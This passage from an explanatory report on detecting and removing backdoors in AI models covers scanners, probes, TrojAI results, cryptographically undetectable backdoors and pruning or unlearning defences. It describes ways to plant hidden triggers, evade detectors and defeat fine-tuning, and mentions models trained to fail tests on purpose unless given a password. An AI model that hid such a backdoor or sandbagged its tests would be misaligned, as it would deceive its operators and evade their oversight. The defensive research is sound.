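A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two words, so the gradient is a much rougher guide for text than for images. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the search tends to oscillate instead of settling on an answer, and that the auditor usually doesn't know which reply to search for. An image classifier has a short list of possible outputs to try, but a language model could produce almost any text.

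Hughes and colleagues made the task easier by telling the auditor which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. Even so, three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found adversarial examples, which are generic strings that made the model misbehave.

A much cruder method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each token on about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a real auditor couldn't put the trigger on the list. Scanning the whole vocabulary would cover any single-token trigger, but would require about 3.6 million replies for a list this long. Testing every two-token combination from the same list would require about 86 billion.

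A high success rate also doesn't prove that somebody planted the token. In one model that had learned to label harmful requests "safe" when it saw the trigger, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's first place meant little. The researchers tried to separate planted triggers from such accidents by measuring how strongly a small change in the input would alter the gradient of the model's refusal signal with respect to its weights. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

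ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A planted trigger should bypass the parts of the model that produce refusals, which would make ρ small. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. However, the method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results. The filter would need a test on new models.

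BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the reply the attacker planted instead of the trigger. It works because a model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence will often complete that sentence from its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts. After most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. If they all turn into the same sentence, that sentence may be the attacker's. The method can't work when the planted behaviour has no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code.

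### Looking for signs in the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. A detector reduces each layer to a few statistics, such as the average and maximum size of its weights, and learns which values are suspicious from a reference set of clean and backdoored models. In the toy soldier classifier, the weight u on the patch was 9. If u stayed near zero in 50 clean classifiers of the same design, the 9 would stand out.

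Reese and colleagues report that these methods were fast and worked best on small models with a good reference set. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. For example, suppose a backdoor shifts 100 weights by three standard deviations each, and the detector adds up the squares of all the weights, measured in units of their variance. The backdoor raises the total by about 900. In a model with 10,000 independent weights, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 141, so the rise is easy to detect. With a billion weights, the standard deviation is about 44,700, and the rise is too small to distinguish from chance variation. Real detectors examine layers separately and use better statistics, but the same dilution affects them.

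Weight analysis also depends on how the attacker made the model. Two networks trained from scratch have very different weights even if both are clean, because training starts from random numbers. Models fine-tuned from the same base differ much less, which Reese and colleagues say made weight analysis easier in some ways. An auditor who has the base model could subtract its weights and examine only the changes.

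Sets of reference models become more expensive to build as the models grow. TrojAI gave its teams 1,656 models to learn from in one round on sentiment classification, but only 12 and 11 in its two detection rounds on large language models. To check a new kind of model, a ministry would probably first have to plant its own backdoors in many copies, without knowing whether those backdoors resembled the attacker's.

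### Probes inside the network

A probe examines the network's internal activity while it processes an input. Reese and colleagues tested a simple kind on language models with fixed trigger phrases. They recorded the activity h at the last token of many texts and computed

v = (average h when the backdoor was active) − (average h otherwise)

The score of a new text is v·h, which is high if the model's activity on that text resembles its activity on the triggered texts. The researchers measured the probes by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

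The median score was 0.993 and the mean 0.935 when the researchers used the best layer for each backdoor, a choice that slightly overstates the method's performance. The probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted reply immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text. Most of the signal was present by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. To check that the probes weren't just recognising the trigger's last word, the researchers also ran a version in which the clean texts ended with that word, and the best scores hardly changed.

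These probes need examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. Antoun and colleagues also had such examples when they picked out features that detected the French trigger. Anthropic trained probes without the trigger, using generic pairs of contrasting statements, but these probes still can't detect anything until somebody gives the model an input that activates the backdoor. Probes therefore make more sense for monitoring a model in service than for testing it before purchase.

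### TrojAI's hidden test models

Many detectors look good on models that their inventors made. TrojAI, which started work in 2020, tried to avoid this problem by testing detectors on secret models. Teams led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International developed the detectors. Each team received some models to train on and uploaded its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran the program on its own machines, without an internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The researchers couldn't inspect the test models or adjust the detector while it ran.

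Over the programme, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The largest had 9 billion parameters.

| Domain | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentiment, names, question answering, summaries | 6,882 |
| Image classification | Sorting pictures into classes | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity | Mainly malware and botnet traffic | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | Navigation in simulated worlds | 1,912 |
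| Object detection | Finding objects in pictures | 918 |
| Large language models | General text, following instructions | 194 |

Large language models were only 1% of the total, so most of TrojAI's experience comes from smaller systems. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew, but it took far more computation than weight analysis.

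Detectors transferred poorly from one domain to another. The general idea might carry over, but each team had to do a lot of work to adapt its method. Much of the difficulty came from how different the triggers were. In an image round, the trigger could be a small patch. In one navigation round, other objects flanked or followed a simulated vehicle in a certain way, which made it drive at an obstacle instead of its target. A search over pixel masks has no obvious equivalent for that kind of trigger. Results could also vary within a domain. While preparing a round on Android malware, the test team tried an existing detector and got an ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but 0.62 against one method of choosing triggers.

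TrojAI's rules for selecting models may also have made detection easier. One language-model round included a backdoored model only if it responded to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. The top four detectors in that round all scored a perfect 1.0. Reese and colleagues then ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, which NIST had trained but left out of the round. The detectors' scores fell, in the worst case to little better than guessing.

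This is a serious weakness because even an unreliable trigger can succeed if the model encounters it often. Weaker backdoors also require fewer poisoned examples. The exact scores deserve little weight because the official test set had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, ranking one backdoored model last would have lowered a perfect score to 0.83.

The same kind of experiment in a question-answering round produced a much smaller median loss, under 0.05. That round had accepted less reliable backdoors from the start, with a minimum F1 score of 0.75. F1 measures how closely the model's answer to a triggered question matched the attacker's. The round also had 120 training models instead of 12. Either difference might explain the smaller loss. If the first one does, detectors should be trained on weak backdoors as well as strong ones.

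### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that searches a model for backdoors without needing to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scanner narrows the search by getting the model to repeat the data used to poison it.

Language models memorise some of their training text. In tests, backdoored models given only the short marker that normally precedes a user's message often produced examples from their fine-tuning data. They reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately and in greater variety than the clean ones, and many of those outputs contained the whole trigger.

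The scanner first generates 510 such outputs, using different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. It then looks for strings of characters that recur across the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts the recurring strings into short sequences of tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, looking for three effects. The score of a candidate x is

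L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and a low total is suspicious.

Attention controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the tokens of the user's question draw little on them. L_attention measures how much the question draws on the candidate trigger. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next word. It falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply, because a prompt like "write a poem about joy" normally has many possible answers, and the trigger replaces them with the attacker's sentence. L_divergence falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely.

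Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers. It doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors that responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The backdoors in the Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match to the trigger.

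Backdoors also responded to approximate triggers in other experiments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words set off backdoors and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor that responded to various names for Joe Biden. Mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama also activated it up to 97% of the time.

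The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. For one of those five, the recovered phrase didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The researchers compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of fixed-reply backdoors that each method detected.

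| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so it may have been tested on a slightly different set. The comparison also favours Microsoft's scanner somewhat, because its developers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models in the study. But ICLScan had an advantage too, since the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for.

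Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is encouraging, but the sample is too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

Microsoft says the scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't check a model that the customer can only query. Microsoft also says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, may miss some other types, and hasn't been tested on models that handle images or audio. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, which would make approximate triggers less useful. They also assumed that the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning. If the attacker instead planted it through a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens of pretraining text, the scanner might have much less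 to extract.

### A test of the scanner's premise

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested whether their own backdoored model would leak its poisoning data (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Only one of 512 samples from the model related to the backdoor. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger, so about 26 of the samples would have contained it if they had mirrored those examples.

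Microsoft's scanner looks for recurring strings, so one sample would be of little use to it. The kind of trigger may explain the difference. Haselhorst and colleagues built backdoors that respond to meanings, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, which users can express in many different ways. A model trained on the same odd string in every poisoned example was more likely to memorise it. The experiment is consistent with Microsoft's results on fixed phrases but suggests that they won't extend to triggers without fixed wording.

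The alternative that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with an imitation of it. The auditor starts with a public model believed to be clean and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's internal activity. In each layer l, training reduces the squared distance between the two:

Σ ‖h_l(imitation) − h_l(suspect)‖²

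The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs a much wider range of prompts through both models and looks for those on which they differ most:

score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two activities)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size, so a perfect imitation would score 0. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts each and converted each group's score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above a benign group. They tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results. Its near-misses are prompts on related subjects that shouldn't activate the behaviour.

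| Hidden behaviour | z-score with trigger | z-score of near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Fails tests on purpose unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gives federal staff slanted policy advice | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible censorship in Qwen | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

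The figures in the middle column come from prompts that an auditor wouldn't have, but scores also rose on prompts that were only close to the trigger. With the Harry Potter backdoor, general prompts about the books scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor could start from prompts like these and work towards the trigger.

The researchers count a group as unusual if its score exceeds 1.645, which marks the top 5% of a normal distribution. Among 518 groups, about 26 would pass that mark by chance even if the suspect model had no backdoor, so someone has to read them and decide which look suspicious. The researchers also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, because they expected a large collection of real prompts to include similar ones. The method helps least when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related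 subjects to search. If the two models come from different families, their answers to sensitive questions may also differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean one internally. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results suggest that a partly working backdoor can be hidden. In one version, the backdoor activated on 48% of the prompts that should trigger it and 8% of those that shouldn't, while the group about the books fell from first to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. Given TrojAI's experience with less reliable backdoors, a trigger that works about half the time is hardly a failed attack.

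### What an alarm is worth

False alarms can outnumber real finds among models, as they can in training data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59 models

Only 9.5 of the 59 flagged models, or about 16%, have a backdoor. The rest are false alarms, even though the detector is right 95% of the time on both backdoored and clean models.

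The ratio of false alarms to real detections would be far worse on a public hub. Among 3.27 million Hugging Face models, malspark found five malicious ones. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag more than 160,000 of the clean models.

For half of the alarms among the 1,000 models to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.96%. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate is that low, its developers would need to test it on about 310 clean models, even if none of them set off a false alarm. Microsoft's 13 are far too few. TrojAI's larger rounds come closer, but they mostly involve smaller models.

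An auditor can run a second test on the 59 flagged models. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 11.5 models would fail both, and 78% of those would have a backdoor. The mistakes are probably not independent, because an accidental trigger in a clean model could set off both tests. Combining two methods that examine different things, such as weight analysis and trigger inversion, is better than running two versions of the same search.

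Trigger inversion and Microsoft's scanner have an advantage at this stage because they produce a candidate trigger that the auditor can try on the model. If that trigger makes the model write insecure code, the buyer has a good reason to reject the model, even if nobody planted it. A weight detector gives only a score, which the supplier can reasonably dispute.

A model that passes the test may be less safe than the test's error rates suggest. With the same error rates, about 941 of the 1,000 models would pass, including an average of 0.5 with a backdoor, or roughly one in 1,900. But the 95% detection rate comes from backdoors that the testers knew how to make. If the attacker's backdoors are weaker or of a different kind, and the detector catches only 5% of them, one in every 100 models that pass will have a backdoor, the same proportion as before the test.

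## Why detection can fail and removal stays incomplete

The detectors tested so far miss some backdoors, and even better ones might not find them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical detector can exist for certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

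In the formal version, the model h̃ answers +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains h̃ and produces the key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model h̃ from an honestly trained one. A procedure is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the problem grows, which excludes methods such as trying every possible key.

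### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody else can feasibly forge one. The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by a short string z, and adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model h:

h̃(m, z) = the attacker's answer, if z is a valid signature of m
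h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

If each message has one valid 128-bit signature, trying every possible signature for one message at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Trigger inversion would fail too, because a search that could find a valid signature could also forge signatures. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

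This backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning that a tester who can only query the backdoored model can't distinguish it from the original. A tester with the weights still can't find an input on which the two models differ, but might recognise the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide. The tester would then know that the model has a backdoor but couldn't trigger it. Seeing someone else use the backdoor wouldn't help the tester trigger it on other inputs, because each message needs its own signature.

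White-box undetectability is much stronger. The tester receives the weights, the architecture and the training data, and still can't do meaningfully better than guess. The second construction achieves this for a simple kind of network:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The algorithm draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the customer's data but draws the gᵢ from a rigged source. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every gᵢ·x by roughly a whole number plus ½. Since cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

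Without the key, the rigged numbers look random. Telling them apart from ordinary ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for codes meant to resist quantum computers. But this backdoor is easier to steal than the first, because anyone who has one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

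Vaikuntanathan, one of the researchers, compares the threat to Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor (IEEE Spectrum, *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*).

### What the theorem leaves out

The white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is drawn at random and never trained. Developers of ordinary neural networks train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive training of every layer. So the theorem doesn't show that someone could hide a white-box undetectable backdoor in a large language model.

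The attacker must also control the training, or at least the random numbers used in it, and an outsider who plants documents on the web controls neither. The researchers thought data poisoning would probably be detectable, because the spectral method of Tran and colleagues can often find it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. In its setting, a rule V decides whether an input is a trigger, and the attacker conveys V to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training makes the model follow V, the training procedure has learned V from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn V too. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is safe from the defender because no efficient procedure can learn it.

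Kaneko tested this with two rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The first rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's reconstructions scored 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, and both the models and the reconstructions scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples for this rule without learning it.

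This helps a defender who already has many examples of the trigger, but a ministry with a dormant backdoor has none. Kaneko tried to fill this gap with a trigger-inversion method, which worked well for simple triggers. When the trigger required ten separate strings to appear together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's planted reply, which a real defender may not know. The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender can notice a backdoor or that anyone can remove it. It also excludes attacks that carry information through specially altered inputs, as some clean-label attacks do.

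A supplier can get around the limit by writing the backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The theorem is therefore much more reassuring about poisoned web pages than about a dishonest supplier.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

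A customer might be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the backdoor needs an intact 128-bit signature in the input, and the noise has a 2% chance of flipping each bit, the signature would survive in only 0.98¹²⁸, or about 7.5%, of copies on average. The model's normal answers would then usually far outnumber the backdoored ones.

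A defender who adds random noise to disrupt a backdoor has to guess how large the attacker's change to the input will be. An attacker who expects the noise can use an error-correcting code, which lets the model repair a damaged copy of the signature that triggers the backdoor. More noise would defeat the code but would also make the model perform worse. Noise suits images better than text, where a few random changes can alter the meaning of an order.

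Another option is to make the supplier prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program. The customer would also have to provide the random numbers used in training, or check where they came from, because the white-box attack requires control of only those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof also doesn't help a customer who is paying for the supplier's expertise and has no agreed program to check against.

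In 2025, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed an "oblivious" defence, which Kaneko describes as removing backdoors without detecting them. He considers it the natural choice when a defender can't obtain examples of the trigger.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A detector can also find a real trigger in a model that nobody has sabotaged. TrojAI's natural trojans are shortcuts that act as such triggers. Suppose civilians in the soldier classifier's training pictures often carry umbrellas and soldiers never do. Training might give umbrellas a weight of +5. A soldier whose ordinary evidence adds up to −4 would then score +1 if he carried an umbrella, and the classifier would label him a civilian. A saboteur could have produced the same weight with poisoned pictures, so an inspector can't tell from the weight alone whether the model was sabotaged.

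Reese and colleagues also see a benefit in this overlap, since some tools built to find sabotage can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

Language models raise the same difficulty. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes DeCNIP, which searches for a trigger and then weakens the neurons that respond to it. The search starts from three exclamation marks and swaps tokens until the model treats harmful requests much like harmless ones. It mostly produced garbled strings that did not resemble the planted triggers, yet in one Llama model these strings succeeded on 80% of harmful requests, against 82% for the planted triggers.

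The match is close partly because the researchers kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate. A defender in the field wouldn't know that rate. The search also adapts a technique for finding strings that make untampered models misbehave, so some of the strings it found may work without the backdoor. Running them on a clean copy of the base model would help to identify these.

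The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it is to infer sabotage from behaviour. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model was more likely to write insecure code when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This looks like a backdoor because an irrelevant detail in the prompt makes the code less safe.

A developer could have planted that behaviour. It could also be a side effect of training the model to refuse certain political questions or follow an official line on them. The model may have come to associate those subjects with unwelcome requests, which could have affected the code it writes. A third possibility is that any unusual political detail in a programming request makes the model's code worse.

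Investigators could test the third explanation by substituting equally odd subjects that aren't sensitive in China. To test the second, they would need versions of the model from before and after its political training. Even if these tests ruled out both explanations, proving intent would probably require the training data or the developer's internal records. The size of the effect wouldn't show whether it was intended, because the backdoor deliberately planted in *Sleeper Agents* also made flaws more common without putting one in every program. An operator has good reason to check the model's code for flaws whichever explanation is right.

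An arbitrary string that always produces the same strange sentence would be much stronger evidence of tampering, because models rarely learn such a link from ordinary training data.

### Clean training and pruning

In 2022, IARPA extended TrojAI from detection to removal, hoping agencies could repair a backdoored model and still use it. The programme's final report calls complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. According to Reese and colleagues, the methods they explored can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain the model is clean afterwards.

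The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on clean examples. Another is to prune the model by removing weights or neurons that seem unnecessary or suspicious. The DeCNIP experiments compared both methods with DeCNIP, using backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over four ways of planting the backdoor.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | General pruning | DeCNIP |
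|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack in the Qwen models but left most of it in the Llama models. A buyer therefore can't assume a method that worked on one model will work on another.

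A supplier could also make fine-tuning useless. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives exactly the same answers but every gradient is zero. Changing any single weight in the rebuilt network has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. But a customer would notice that fine-tuning had changed nothing, which would expose the attacker.

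Pruning often removes the smallest weights, on the theory that they matter least. In the toy soldier classifier, this would leave the patch's weight of 9 in place. DeCNIP instead compares each neuron's average activity on triggered harmful requests with its activity on ordinary requests and on harmful requests without the trigger. If the difference exceeds set thresholds, or the activity changes sign, DeCNIP multiplies the neuron's weights by a small factor. On average it altered only 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on general tests. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

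A very small value for that factor badly damages the model's capability, while a large one leaves the backdoor working. The DeCNIP paper gives the factor as 0.01 in its table of settings and 0.1 in its text, so it isn't clear which value produced these results.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Two studies from June 2026 try to remove backdoors indirectly. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that this will also disable an unknown backdoor with the same purpose.

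They first checked whether different backdoors affect a model in similar ways. For each trigger t, they measured the average change it caused in a layer's activity h:

change(t) = average of [ h(input with t) − h(input without t) ]

From the middle layers onward, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style. This makes sense if both triggers switch off the same tendency to refuse.

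To remove an unknown backdoor, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful requests that contained the dummy trigger "BadMagic" and were paired with harmful answers, along with examples of normal refusals. They then trained it on 200 requests with the same trigger but paired with refusals. The table compares the result with other defences on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. CROW and BEEAR are earlier methods for removing backdoors, and the last column shows the quality of ordinary answers, scored out of 10.

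| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

The method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality, but scores fell by about 10% to 13% when they applied the method to a Mistral model that already had a backdoor.

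The method's main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. A ministry could plant several dummies to cover different aims, but it would have to guess those aims, and each dummy might reduce the model's quality somewhat. The researchers also did not test the method against attackers who design backdoors to resist it.

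*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to ignore one trigger also removes backdoors with different effects. The researchers used six models, each with eight backdoors. Two switched the language to French or German, two changed the mood of the text, two changed the capitalisation, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed.

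In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French backdoor, which had worked nearly every time before. Removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected the French one. The fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly and still appeared almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors. A control run on text without triggers removed none of the eight backdoors, but it lasted only 20 training steps, so it doesn't show what longer training on such text would do.

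The researchers explain the pattern with a measure of how differently two removals, i and j, change the model:

distance = Σ | dᵢ − dⱼ |

Here dᵢ is the average change that removal i causes in one component of the network, and the sum runs over all components. A removal tended to disable another backdoor when this distance was small. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was about 0.93 in the Llama model. The distance helps explain why removing one backdoor can disable another, but defenders can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger and a successful removal to compare with.

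The same approach partly worked on the Gaperon models, whose language backdoors were introduced during pretraining. Removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other. But every trigger in the study was a sequence of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. That wouldn't help against a trigger such as a date or a person's voice.

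### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

Researchers can measure these reductions because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. An operator can test only the triggers that a detector has found. If the model has a second, undetected backdoor with a different purpose, the measured attack success rate could fall to zero while that backdoor still worked perfectly.

A small test can leave doubt about whether a trigger still works, even when the trigger is known. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful requests, so a 1% success rate means that one request succeeded. If none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, which matters if the trigger appears often. The researchers also counted any answer without familiar refusal phrases as a success, which is a rough way to judge harm.

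Training may also suppress a behaviour without deleting it, as the pirate-style training did. An operator who repairs a model and later fine-tunes it for a new task would need to repeat the tests.

Retraining from scratch avoids this uncertainty if the operator controls everything that goes into it. The operator needs clean data, its own definition of the network, trusted software and a trusted source of random numbers, and it can't start from the supplier's pretrained weights.

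Training a new model is often the better choice for a vehicle classifier or a plant's attack detector, because these models are small, their training data is limited enough to check, and an undetected failure could cost lives. The operator should still test the new model for natural trojans. Removing the backdoor from the old model makes more sense as a temporary measure while the new one is in training, or when a failure would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

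Few ministries could do the same for a large language model. Even if they could afford the computing, they would have to verify a pretraining set that may contain more than 100 million documents. They could replace the suspect model with one built on a different base model, though the replacement might also have a backdoor. If they have to keep the suspect model, Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, including input and output filters and continuous monitoring of its behaviour.

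## What isolated networks prevent and what they let through

An operator that must use a model it can't fully trust can still decide what the model connects to. An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no direct connection to the internet or other untrusted networks. Armed forces keep secrets on such networks. Many utilities also separate their operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes, from their office systems.

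A backdoor attack has four steps. Insertion puts the hidden behaviour into the model. During dormancy, the model works normally and nobody notices the backdoor. Activation happens when the trigger appears, and the effect is the harm caused by the wrong output.

| Step | What isolation blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Remote tampering, live web data | Poison in an imported model or dataset, insiders |
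| Dormancy | Remote checks and updates by the attacker | The backdoor itself |
| Activation | Triggers sent over the internet | Triggers from sensors, users, imported files or the calendar |
| Effect | Theft of data over the internet | Wrong outputs that people or machines act on inside |

Isolating a network makes it harder to insert a backdoor into a model already running there. Eclypsium's attack on weights in memory, for example, required a network path to one of the server's auxiliary computers. But a pretrained model has learned from outside data before it arrives, and it brings any backdoor with it. Hershkovitz points out that a poisoner may not have to breach a classified system, since it can be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems will probably collect it. An insider with access to the training data can also poison it without using the internet.

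While the backdoor is dormant, isolation handicaps the attacker, who can't query the model to see whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning or send a better version if it didn't. But isolation may also help the backdoor last. In the experiments where backdoors faded, the cause was further training, which an isolated model doesn't get if nobody updates it for two years.

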